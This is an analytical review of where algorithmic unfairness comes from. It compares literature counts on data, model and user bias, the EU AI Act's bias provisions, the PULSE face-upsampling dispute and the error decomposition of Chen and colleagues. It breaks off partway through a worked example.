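Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work that mentions both "software" and "fairness". They narrowed 1,722 results to 95 papers, leaving out surveys and anything shorter than eight pages. They labeled each paper by the kinds of bias it addresses. Of the 95 papers, 64 address model bias, 34 data bias and 13 "user bias". Model bias is the only kind addressed in 51 papers, data bias in 21 and user bias in 9. Another 9 papers address both model and data bias, 4 address all three kinds, and 1 has no label.

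Passages and papers are different units, so it is fairer to compare papers with whole web documents. Data comes up in 55% of the web documents and 36% of the papers, while the model comes up in 40% of the web documents and 67% of the papers. This fits the contrast Holstein and colleagues drew in 2019 between practitioners and academics.

Many of the 95 papers use ready-made datasets, often the same ones. The most popular is Adult Census Income (48 papers), where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Next are German Credit (37), COMPAS (30), Bank Marketing (27) and Default of Credit Card Clients (18). The main health datasets are the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (17), heart disease (14) and diabetes (5), and 11 papers use a dataset on student performance.

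A researcher who downloads one of these tables can immediately test a new algorithm on it, but can't question the people who produced the labels or observe how users respond to the predictions. Reuse on this scale therefore favours papers about models, regardless of where the bias in real products comes from.

"Model bias" is also a looser category than it sounds. Nepomuceno and Petrillo define it as bias produced by a model's structure, algorithm or learning process, yet at least 18 of the 64 papers have the word "testing" in their titles. A typical fairness test gives a model two inputs that differ only in one attribute, such as the person's sex, and checks whether the output changes. This can show that a model treats men and women differently, but not whether the difference comes from the data or from the way the model was built.

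Some papers do not seem to fit their labels. *Bias in human data*, which draws on the social sciences, is listed only under model bias. The method Fairway is also listed only under model bias, although Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, describe it as a way to detect and explain how a model acquires bias from its training data.

Most of the research does not try to trace the causes of bias. Of the 95 papers, 75 try to find bias, 56 to reduce it and 21 to explain it. Among the papers that try to explain it, 13 address model bias, 7 data bias and 7 user bias, so model bias is again the most common. But some of these papers explain which features a classifier relies on rather than how the bias arose.

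### Both counts on the three arrows

The two studies use different categories, so comparing them requires a common scheme. The table below assigns their categories to the arrows of Mehrabi and colleagues' loop, based on each study's examples and definitions. A category with entries in several columns doesn't fit on a single arrow.

| Category | Count | Data to algorithm | Algorithm to user | User to data | No clear place |
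|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grey literature** | | | | | |
| Data and representation | 112 passages | Missing groups, omitted variables | | Historical bias, self-selection | Annotation errors |
| Algorithm or model design | 48 passages | | Too much weight on accuracy | | Opaque models, causal shortcuts |
| Human judgment | 28 passages | Biased choice of features | | Subjective labelling | Over-reliance on AI, uniform teams |
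| Evaluation and transparency | 8 passages | | Inadequate tests | | Limited data sharing |
| Social structure | 7 passages | | | Records of past discrimination | |
| **Research papers** | | | | | |
| Data bias | 34 papers | Unrepresentative or incomplete data | | Historical prejudice | |
| Model bias | 64 papers | | Design and optimisation choices | | Tests that don't trace the cause |
| User bias | 13 papers | | Some interface decisions | | Makers' assumptions, requirements |

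Some of the categories have to be split, and annotation is one example. A clerk's mistake in entering a label belongs on the data-to-algorithm arrow, but an annotator's prejudice against women's CVs belongs on the user-to-data arrow. "Labelling errors" in a blog post could mean either. Nguyen and colleagues also divide labelling into two categories, counting annotation errors as data and subjective labelling as human judgment.

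A model takes a causal shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the outcome but doesn't cause it. Causal shortcuts are also hard to classify as either data bias or algorithmic bias, because the misleading correlation is in the data but the builder's training method allows the model to rely on it.

Data bias leads in the grey literature under the broad, everyday definition, which includes the user-to-data arrow. Adding the seven passages on social structure to the 112 on data gives 119, just over half of the 231 passages. Data would still lead by 119 to 112 even if every other passage belonged on the algorithm-to-user arrow, including all those on human judgment and the 28 that the paper doesn't list.

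The narrow reading counts only the data-to-algorithm arrow, and there the result depends on a number that the paper doesn't give. Let x be the number of the 112 passages that concern historical bias, self-selection or prejudiced annotators. Suppose also that all 28 passages on human judgment belong under user to data, which is the assumption least favourable to the data-to-algorithm arrow. Leaving aside the 28 unlisted passages, the totals are:

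- Data to algorithm: 112 − x
- User to data: x + 28 + 7 = x + 35
- Algorithm to user: at most 48 + 8 = 56

Data to algorithm has more passages than user to data as long as x is 38 or less. If x is 39, which is 35% of the 112 passages, user to data leads by 74 to 73. A share that large is quite possible, because historical bias is a common theme in writing about hiring and policing. The grey literature thus supports the claim that people mostly blame data in the everyday sense, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they mostly blame poor samples and measurements.

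No such change of definition puts data first among the research papers. The count of 34 data papers already uses the broad definition, and a narrower one could only lower it. Removing the model label from the 18 papers with "testing" in their titles leaves 46 model papers, which is still more than 34. The two counts would be equal only if the label were wrong for 30 of the 64 model papers. That is possible, given how loose the category is, but the titles alone don't establish it.

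The 13 papers on "user bias" mostly cover the people who make software, with almost nothing about users in the loop's sense. Nepomuceno and Petrillo use the term for the assumptions and decisions of these makers, such as those who gather requirements or design the interface. The papers include interview studies, documentation guidelines and frameworks for fair design, and none of their titles mentions clicks, ratings or any other response to a system's output. The label could therefore mislead a reader into thinking they cover the third source of bias.

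Users appear almost as rarely among the causes in the grey literature, where the only example of people responding badly to a system's output is over-reliance on AI. The study has some of the best illustrations of feedback, but Nguyen and colleagues classified them as consequences of unfairness. These include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from the public, and recommendation systems that boost racist posts because people click on them. Both would also be causes in the feedback loop.

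### Other counts

An older count of software engineering papers also found that more of them discuss design and models than data. *Software Fairness Debt* (De Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti, 2024) sorted 39 papers from 2017 to 2023 by the root causes they discussed. Counting each paper once per group, 22 discuss bias from design or the model, and 13 discuss bias from training data or history. Ronnie de Souza Santos co-wrote both this count and the one of grey literature, so their opposite results probably reflect a difference between the two kinds of document and not just one researcher's habits. The 2024 paper's list of eight causes is still in use, for example as prompts in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026).

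Soremekun and colleagues classified 164 papers by purpose. Of these, 35 (21%) study bias in datasets or build better datasets. Their table lists 44 papers (27%) on testing, debugging, auditing and reducing bias in software, though their text gives the share as about 33%. The journal version, Soremekun, Papadakis and Cordy (2025), covers the same number of papers as the 2022 preprint, whose search ended early that year, so its evidence is probably older than its date suggests.

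In the wider research literature, whether algorithmic or data bias covers more topics can depend on how a single topic is classified. Jarrahi and colleagues' topic analysis produced 18 topics: five under algorithmic bias, four under data bias, three under social and ethical bias, and six under particular applications. The algorithmic group includes class imbalance, where a dataset has far fewer examples of one outcome than of another, because the papers propose better classification methods. But the imbalance is in the records, and moving this topic to data bias would put data ahead by five to four. Then moving "systematic preference", a data topic whose most typical words concern optimisation and search, to algorithmic bias would put algorithms ahead by five to four again. The topics also differ in size, so a one-topic lead is weak evidence of which kind of bias has more papers.

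Data bias comes up more often in public health. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025) rated how thoroughly 35 studies discussed bias. Six never mentioned data bias and 13 never addressed model bias. The discussions were thin, and only two studies reached even a moderate rating on data bias. Most remarks concerned missing values, class imbalance or unrepresentative samples, and few linked these problems to unfair results. The review also counted a model's tendency to favour the majority class as model bias, although imbalanced data often directly causes this tendency.

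Researchers seldom define bias precisely enough to settle such cases. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from leading AI, language and fairness venues and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition. Of these, 61 offered examples instead, and 94 relied on a mathematical formula or score. One such formula is the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of retrieved images. Like the selection-rate difference, it measures a gap without identifying its source.

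Developer forums might show what practitioners discuss when no researcher is asking. *Understanding Fairness in Software Engineering* (2024), the closest count, searched eight Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow, and found 1,354 candidate posts. The 136 that met its criteria were about human and social matters at work, such as pay and hiring, rather than fairness in machine learning. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) collected 4,212 discussions about 13 fairness libraries, but these are about using the tools.

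The files that accompany software also contain little information about causes. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) identified six themes in 265 documents published with open-source models, including data quality and risks in the model's behaviour. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) analysed 40,079 files of instructions that developers write for AI coding agents. In those files, fairness mostly meant accessibility and support for different languages and regions, and a close reading of 702 samples found no instructions about discrimination.

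## Why data gets most of the attention

Practitioners may name data most often as the source of unfair results because it causes most of them. They may also find a dataset easier to examine or change than a model, or more comfortable to blame than a design decision. Each explanation gives different reasons to expect who would point to data and when, so studies of how teams work offer some evidence on each.

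### What teams can see early

A team has records before it has a model, so it can check the records for faults first. Finding missing groups can be as simple as counting. An engineer who worked on gesture recognition told Holstein and colleagues that it would help to tag each example in a test set with the traits that mattered for fairness, then check that every tag had enough examples. A team can't run an equivalent check on a model it hasn't built, or on users who haven't seen the model's output.

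More teams now seem to check their data for bias early. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. An early study found that teams often neglected fairness when deciding what problem a system should solve, but several from 2024 and 2025 describe teams already checking their training data for bias at that stage. About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, so part of the change may be in what practitioners have learned to say.

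Other faults in data stay hidden for a long time. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for fields such as health, farming and wildlife conservation in India, the United States and four African countries. Of these, 49 had experienced at least one "data cascade", the paper's term for a data problem that compounds and causes trouble later. Teams often noticed only when the system performed badly or clients complained, and the slowest cascades took two to three years to appear.

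Counting the records would not reveal some of these faults. Eye-disease models trained on clean images failed when new images had specks of dust on them. A practitioner in India who worked on credit assessment said that insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong 10 to 15% of the time, and that nobody could correct them.

Early inspection is therefore a better explanation for why people talk about missing groups than for why they talk about data in general. It also fits the 2024 interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues, in which professionals recognised bias in training data more readily than historical bias, which is harder to see in the records.

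### What teams can change

Most of the practitioners Holstein and colleagues surveyed said their teams had some control over data collection. A team that buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it and usually can't change the seller's training data. It can change only the examples it adds, the records it tests on and how it presents the output. Teams that buy models therefore have at least as much reason to focus on users as on data.

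Control over data can also be loose. One software engineer described their team's collection practices to Holstein and colleagues as "almost like the wild west", and a data scientist said the team took in whatever was available. The people who gather the data often do not build the model. Of the respondents asked about this, 52% said tools to help the two groups communicate would be very or extremely useful.

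The interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues are a better test of whether control explains why people name data as the problem, because 74% of the practitioners had collected data from scratch and many could change both the data and the model. Practitioners often raised the model's score by adjusting its settings and left the quality of the data alone. If control were the explanation, they should have worked on the data at least as much. Control may still determine whether a team can fix its data.

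### Public datasets and courses

Researchers often work with public datasets that they did not collect. *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (2024) shows how much of machine learning practice this leaves out by comparing topics in interviews with topics in research articles. Handling bias, understanding the data and ensuring its quality each came up in 70 to 95% of the interviews but in under 25% of the articles. Labelling came up in at least half of the interviews but in under 18% of the articles. Monitoring a model after release appeared almost only in interviews.

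The counts of software engineering papers suggest that reusing such datasets leads researchers to focus on models rather than users. This reuse doesn't directly explain why practitioners blame data.

Public datasets may still influence practitioners through their education. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that AI courses used small, clean datasets and taught them to build models, but rarely to collect or clean data. Graduates of such courses would first encounter messy data at work. Faults in data could then be more noticeable to them than faults in modelling, which their courses had prepared them for, though no study has tested this.

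### Who gets the blame

Calling the data biased implies that the system would be acceptable with better data. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* reported a dispute over this in 2019. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, had written that "Bias in data can be fixed." Abeba Birhane, a researcher at University College Dublin, argued that developers should first ask whether a tool was necessary at all. Two years earlier, Joy Buolamwini of MIT had found that face recognition systems struggled with women and people with darker skin. Companies responded mostly by gathering more pictures of under-represented groups, while Buolamwini and others argued that nobody should use the technology without tight regulation.

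The dispute shows that talk of biased data can leave out a designer's most basic decision, whether to build the system. It doesn't show that people talk this way to avoid responsibility. Holstein and colleagues promised interviewees that they would not link findings to particular people or companies. This gave interviewees less reason to protect their employers, and most still named the data.

In some of the projects that Sambasivan and colleagues describe, blame shifted to the people who collected the data. A researcher in wildlife conservation complained that field workers often forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes. A health project in India found that 25 to 30% of doctors' recordings were too short to use. But these projects had often added data collection to the work of nurses, farmers and patrollers without adequate pay or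 training. One community health worker in India collected good data at first, then stopped making the effort because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month either way. Someone who saw only the dataset would call this a data problem, though it began with a decision about how to run the project.

### Little credit for data work

Sambasivan and colleagues found that employers did not reward people for improving data, even if practitioners believed it mattered most. Their paper's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", quotes a practitioner in Indian healthcare. Papers on new models brought citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and often went unnoticed. Clients expected "magic" from AI and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection and labelling.

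The table shows the four main sources of data cascades, with the number of people who reported each. Some people reported several.

| Source of the trouble | People (of 53) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messy physical conditions | 29 | Weather shifts a traffic camera, and the model misses violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 23 | A model predicts poaching sites from records that omit most attacks |
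| Conflicting rewards | 17 | Field workers leave a GPS app on the wrong setting |
| Poor documentation | 11 | Collaborators change the format of a dataset, and a robotics team loses four months of work |

Conflicting rewards affected 8 of the 14 practitioners in Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. The US practitioners mostly reused existing sources such as satellite images, so they depended less on the goodwill of busy field workers.

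Later studies suggest that data work still has low status. One person interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". Interviewees said that few conferences gave priority to work on datasets, although some major ones had opened special tracks for it. The interviewees create datasets for a living, so they have an interest in more recognition for this work. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) similarly reports that a project's partners valued AI as a way to tackle hate speech but often gave less thought to the data work behind it.

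Two surveys from 2025 found that work on data bias was less common than general data work or the belief that diverse data improves fairness. In *Advancing Data Equity*, a survey of people who work on language technology, 76.6% had collected or annotated training data, but only 23.4% had experience reducing bias in it. Malik and colleagues found that 87% of respondents thought diverse datasets made AI fairer, while 41% said their organisation audited its datasets for bias.

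There are some signs of improvement. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which good documentation counts towards practitioners' performance targets. But this documentation supports the continuous evaluation of models, so the targets don't necessarily reward anyone for better data.

The low status of data work may help explain why practitioners blame data. When employers reward work on models and neglect data, the data is likely to have more faults, so practitioners have good reason to complain about it. If so, data could be the largest cause of unfairness partly because so few people get credit for improving it.

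Sambasivan and colleagues found that 92% of practitioners had experienced a data cascade. This shows that data problems are common in this kind of work, but not how much unfairness they cause or whether they are its largest cause. They asked mainly about data, so they have no comparable figure for faults in models or in how people use them. A cascade can also consist of wasted time or an abandoned project, with no group treated worse than another.

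### What the EU AI Act requires

Laws could also direct attention to data. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applications. Most of these duties apply to the *provider*, which develops the system, and some apply to the *deployer*, which uses it. An employer that builds and uses its own recruiting tool is both a provider and a deployer.

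The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), these were the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption. They took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A system released before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

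Three articles deal directly with parts of the loop. The table summarises their wording as of late 2026. The Omnibus changed Article 10 but not Articles 14 or 15.

| Article | Bias | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bias in training, validation and testing data | Examine the datasets for harmful bias, then take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it |
| 14 | Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Enable the people who oversee the system to remain aware of it |
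| 15 | Feedback loops | If the system keeps learning after release, minimise the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs |

The article on data goes into far more detail about bias than the other two. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists eight matters that data practices must cover, from the origin of the data to gaps in it. One is the provider's assumptions about what the data measure. In the hiring example, the employer should therefore ask whether "hired" is a good proxy for ability. The article also requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" and to suit the place and setting where people will use the system. It requires providers to look for bias beyond missing groups, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

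One of the five points about human oversight on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers automation bias. Other points help counter it indirectly, since overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and override it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is too weak. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but over-reliance happens in the deployer's organisation and depends on the system's design and the setting. A regulator would also struggle to prove over-reliance, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. In the hiring example, knowing about automation bias would not give the busy recruiter time to open the second screen of candidates.

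The rule on feedback loops is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it covers systems that "continue to learn" after release. A chatbot that updates itself from each conversation clearly qualifies, but the recruiting tool is a less clear case because the employer retrains it once a year. Even if the rule doesn't cover the tool, the employer would still have to examine the new training data for bias under Article 10. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that earlier legal scholarship paid little attention to the Act's robustness requirements, which include the rule on feedback loops.

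The three articles are least specific about bias that comes from the model itself. Article 10 mentions "relevant design choices", but as part of good data practice. None of the articles explicitly requires a provider to check whether the training objective widens a gap between groups, although the Act's general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights could require it.

### Sensitive data

To compare groups, a team needs to know who belongs to them. European privacy law restricts the use of special categories of data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex is not a special category, so an employer can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, 49% of respondents named a lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a challenge. A data scientist in automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that their team had built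 a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses. The tool was unreliable, and the team decided not to use it.

The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, under Article 10(5). The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a wider permission in a new Article 4a. A provider can rely on it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why the data was necessary and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The new article extends the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The EU said it included deployers because their actions can also cause harmful bias.

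Article 4a already applies, more than a year before the first duties under Article 10, so that providers can prepare. The old permission was in the article on data, but it was never limited to finding faults in datasets. Once a team knows which group each person belongs to, it can compare how the system and its users treat each group, whatever causes any difference.

### Standards and the order of events

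Voluntary guidance divides the subject more evenly. NIST SP 1270, published in 2022 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society and overlaps with historical bias, a user-to-data bias. Statistical bias includes unrepresentative samples and errors in models, and human bias covers the judgment of the people who build or use a system. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report from 2021, groups the sources into human cognitive bias, data bias and engineering decisions. Unlike NIST's scheme and the three articles of the AI Act, it has a separate category for the builder's choices.

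European standards bodies are drafting more detailed documents to support the Act. The *Data and data governance guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, mentions one draft on dataset governance and another on managing bias in AI systems. The second draft has a broad title, but the agency mentions it in a guide to data. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold deployers as well as providers accountable for it.

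On paper, the rules cover every part of the loop, but they are most specific about data. A company working through the AI Act will probably spend more time on its datasets than on how recruiters read a list. But the Act can't be why practitioners first focused on data, because Holstein and colleagues published their interviews in 2019 and the European Commission didn't publish its first draft of the Act until April 2021. The Act is more likely to reinforce that focus once companies have to comply.

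## Arguments and theory about where bias comes from

Whether the attention to data is justified depends on where bias comes from. Researchers argued about this in public in June 2020, after an image tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Some saw a simple case of skewed training data, while others thought this explanation was too narrow and understated the responsibility of the people who design models. A 2018 theorem makes part of the question more precise by splitting a gap in accuracy between two groups into parts that need different remedies.

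### The PULSE dispute

The tool, PULSE, came from Duke University (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). Many different sharp faces look identical once blurred, so PULSE invents a face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk, rather than trying to recover the original. It uses StyleGAN, a model from the chip company NVIDIA that turns lists of random numbers into realistic faces. PULSE starts with a random list. It generates a face from the list, shrinks the face, compares it with the blurred picture and adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch, repeating these steps 100 times.

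The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can …* (2020) reports that the tool also made pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white. Yann LeCun, who had argued in 2019 that biased data could be fixed, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." StyleGAN, which generated the faces, had learned from photographs of mostly white people. LeCun said that if the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African.

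Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* also quotes a talk she gave that month, in which she said many people now understood the need for diverse datasets but their understanding had stopped there. According to VentureBeat, her main message was that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics. On this view, a face recognition program that worked equally well for everyone could still do harm if the police used it mainly against one group.

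LeCun then narrowed his claim, saying he had meant only that data caused the bias in PULSE. He listed five possible causes of bias in general: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. He also explained why he ranked data first, according to a record of the exchange in the online magazine The Gradient. Older systems relied on features that people designed by hand, which could favour some groups. Modern neural networks learn their features from raw inputs such as pixels, and LeCun argued that choosing one standard network over another does not favour people of a certain type. His fuller argument is better than his original tweet because he acknowledged other causes and explained why they might now matter less.

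Other researchers still objected. The computer scientist Charles Isbell pointed out that letting a system learn its own features is also a design choice, and that it makes the builder dependent on perfect data. As a remedy, LeCun preferred showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was also an algorithmic choice, and it can indeed be done without changing the stored records. Balancing the categories also differs from making a dataset representative. The Verge noted that a set of faces that mirrored the British population would be mostly white, and that a model trained on it could work better on white faces.

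El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the choice of loss function affects bias even when the dataset is complete. He predicted that an image sharpener trained on squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one trained on absolute error might make more people look Black. Menon and colleagues' mathematics supports part of this argument. Squared error pushes a model towards the average of the sharp faces that fit the blurred image, weighted by how common they are, whereas absolute error pushes it towards the median. But the direction El Mhamdi predicted is doubtful, because if most of the fitting faces are white, the median will follow the majority more closely than the average does.

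Menon and colleagues tested PULSE itself. In a revised version of their paper, they considered four possible sources of the bias.

| Possible source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE searches only the part of StyleGAN's input space that yields realistic faces | They varied the region searched | No apparent effect |
| StyleGAN has no matching face for some people | They ran PULSE five times on each of 100 pictures per group | It found a match for 79.2% of Black, 83.4% of white and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic people |
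| Matching faces exist, but the search misses them | They tried many random starting points | No apparent effect |
| StyleGAN favours white faces | They cited an earlier study of its output | 72.6% of generated faces were white and 10.1% Black |

Menon and colleagues concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN. This only partly supports LeCun, because 72.6% is the share of white faces among those the model generates, not among the photographs it learned from. If the photographs had the same mix, StyleGAN reproduced their skew, and if a smaller share of them showed white people, it increased the skew. Menon and colleagues mention that StyleGAN may have increased it, since generators of this kind sometimes neglect the rarer parts of their training data.

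The artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same Obama picture and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different random points. This would make PULSE's search method partly responsible for the bias, but it conflicts with Menon and colleagues' result for random starts, and a handful of faces is too few to settle the question. Retraining StyleGAN on different photographs would test LeCun's claim directly, but neither Klingemann nor Menon's team did this.

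PULSE's developers also chose StyleGAN, and they noticed the bias only on pictures from outside their test set. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, called the failure to test for it negligent. In the loop of data, algorithm and user bias, that failure would be evaluation bias, which belongs to the step from algorithm to user.

### Hooker's argument that models are not impartial

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues against the claim that a model merely reflects its data. She starts from the fact that people who train models already know that the architecture, loss and training settings affect accuracy on a test set. It would be strange if the same choices had no effect on how errors are distributed across groups.

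Hooker compares a model's limited capacity to a fixed supply of bricks for a house, where a larger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Training for average accuracy mostly favors getting common cases right, so a group with few records has little influence on the result. Later choices can then hurt that group most, as compressing a model or adding privacy protection did in experiments Hooker cites.

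Hooker also argues that repairing the data is often impractical. The builder has to know in advance which sensitive features cause the harm, and needs complete labels for those features and all their proxies. This is rarely the case for large collections of images, video or text. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that records about people often reflect existing inequalities, so a perfectly balanced dataset may be impossible to obtain. Changing the model's design may be easier than repairing the data. Hooker worries that people who call bias a data problem will treat it as somebody else's responsibility.

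She still describes harm as the product of data and design together, and most of her examples begin with a group with too few records. A defender of LeCun's view could reply that design does little harm without that shortage. Changing the design is also not always easier than fixing the data, since training a model to narrow a gap between groups usually requires the same group labels.

### Location and responsibility

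A better test of the data account is a case where the records are complete and correct but the result is still unfair. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophy paper released online in 2025, gives several. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then took too long to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The names were accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

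Alphabetical order is harmless in other settings. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where nearly all of about 80 students had surnames beginning with Z and were Asian. They had the same desks, light and paper as everyone else, so the sorting disadvantaged nobody. Stinson treats an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task, and the same rules can be fair for one task and unfair for another.

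Another example is *k-means*, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. It places k centres to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their nearest centres. A health service might use it to choose sites for two clinics along a road, with 100 people living at kilometre 0, 100 at kilometre 2 and 10 at kilometre 6. With clinics at 0 and 2, only the 10 remote people have to travel, for a total of 40 km. With clinics at 1 and 6, the remote people don't have to travel, but the other 200 travel 1 km each, for a total of 200 km. The first plan also has the lower total when the distances are squared, at 160 against 200. The unequal result comes from minimising the total, and a planner who minimised the longest journey would choose the second plan from the same map.

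The algorithm used to grade British A-levels in 2020 is a less clear-cut case. After the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, it adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. A pupil at a school that had never produced an A*, the top grade, could not receive one. Stinson locates this bias in the model because the historical results were complete. Those results also reflected unequal schooling, which is historical bias in the data, but a different model could have used them without limiting an individual pupil's grade to what the school had achieved before.

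Stinson uses these cases to argue that algorithms themselves can be biased, but separates the location of a bias from the responsibility for it. A dataset may be biased even though the people who collected it behaved reasonably, and a designer with good intentions may build a biased model. Responsibility depends on what people knew or should have known. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who fails to notice a risk they should have noticed is negligent. Stinson considers the Toronto case a grey area.

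This distinction resolves part of the PULSE dispute. LeCun's narrowed claim was about where the bias came from, while Raji's criticism was about who was responsible for it, so both could be right. The photographs used to train StyleGAN could have caused PULSE to produce white faces, and PULSE's developers could still have been at fault for not testing it on more people. Gebru's objection is broader, because harm can also come from how people use a system.

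### Noise, model bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to find the source of one kind of unfairness, a difference in error between groups. Their result compares three predictions for the same person:

- y\*, the best possible prediction from the available features
- ȳ, the average prediction of models trained on many different samples of the same size
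- ŷ, the prediction of a model trained on one of those samples

With squared error, and Y for the person's actual outcome, the three terms are:

- Noise: N = E[(Y − y\*)²]
- Model bias: B = (y\* − ȳ)²
- Variance: V = E[(ȳ − ŷ)²]

E means an average over the possible outcomes or training samples. Averaging each term over everyone in group 0 or group 1 gives:

error₀ = N₀ + B₀ + V₀

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

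A similar result holds for yes-or-no predictions, but the noise and variance terms are weighted. Variance can reduce error in this case, because when the average prediction is wrong, a model that differs from it is right.

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. It is larger for one group if the features reveal less about that group's outcomes. The remedy is better measurement, usually of additional features. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the expected gap in error between them without using more information or adding bias or variance.

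Model bias, in this technical sense, is the part of the error that arises because a model cannot match the best prediction, however many records it is trained on. For example, a straight line cannot match a curved pattern, and it may fit one group's part of the curve better than another's. The remedy is to use a different class of model. Forcing an existing model to have equal errors across groups often adds bias for one group, so Chen and colleagues advise against it unless the original bias is as low as possible.

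Variance is the error that arises because a model depends on the particular sample it learned from. A flexible model trained on few records of a group may fit chance patterns in those records. The usual remedy is to collect more data, especially from the group with the larger variance.

The differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. If noise is 0.1 higher for women and model bias is 0.1 higher for men, the gap is zero. A builder who then removes the extra model bias for men will open a gap of 0.1, although nobody is worse off.

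To see what more data can achieve, Chen and colleagues train models on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, α and β describe how fast the error falls as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, due to noise and any persistent model bias. The paper applied this to the Adult income data, the most popular fairness dataset in the earlier count of research papers. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the difference between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a difference of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 points in false alarms.

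Part of the remaining gap may come from features that describe men's jobs better than women's. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Among everyone else, the rates were 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest recording managers' jobs in more detail.

Their other tests gave different results. For predicted book ratings, the mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and more reviews of women's books might remove the gap. For a model that predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, counting each group's records would not have revealed which group the model served worst. White patients made up 70.8% of the records, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%.

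### Two groups with opposite slopes

A gap can arise even from perfect records. Suppose a clinic wants to predict the severity of an illness from a blood marker. Let x and y be the differences of the marker and the severity from their averages. Severity rises with the marker in one group, which makes up 90% of patients, so y = x, and falls with it in the other 10%, so y = −x. In each group, x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The records contain no errors, include both groups in their true proportions and are unlimited in number.

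The builder fits one line, y = bx, to all patients. Since x² averages 1, the expected squared error is:

L(b) = 0.9(1 − b)² + 0.1(−1 − b)²

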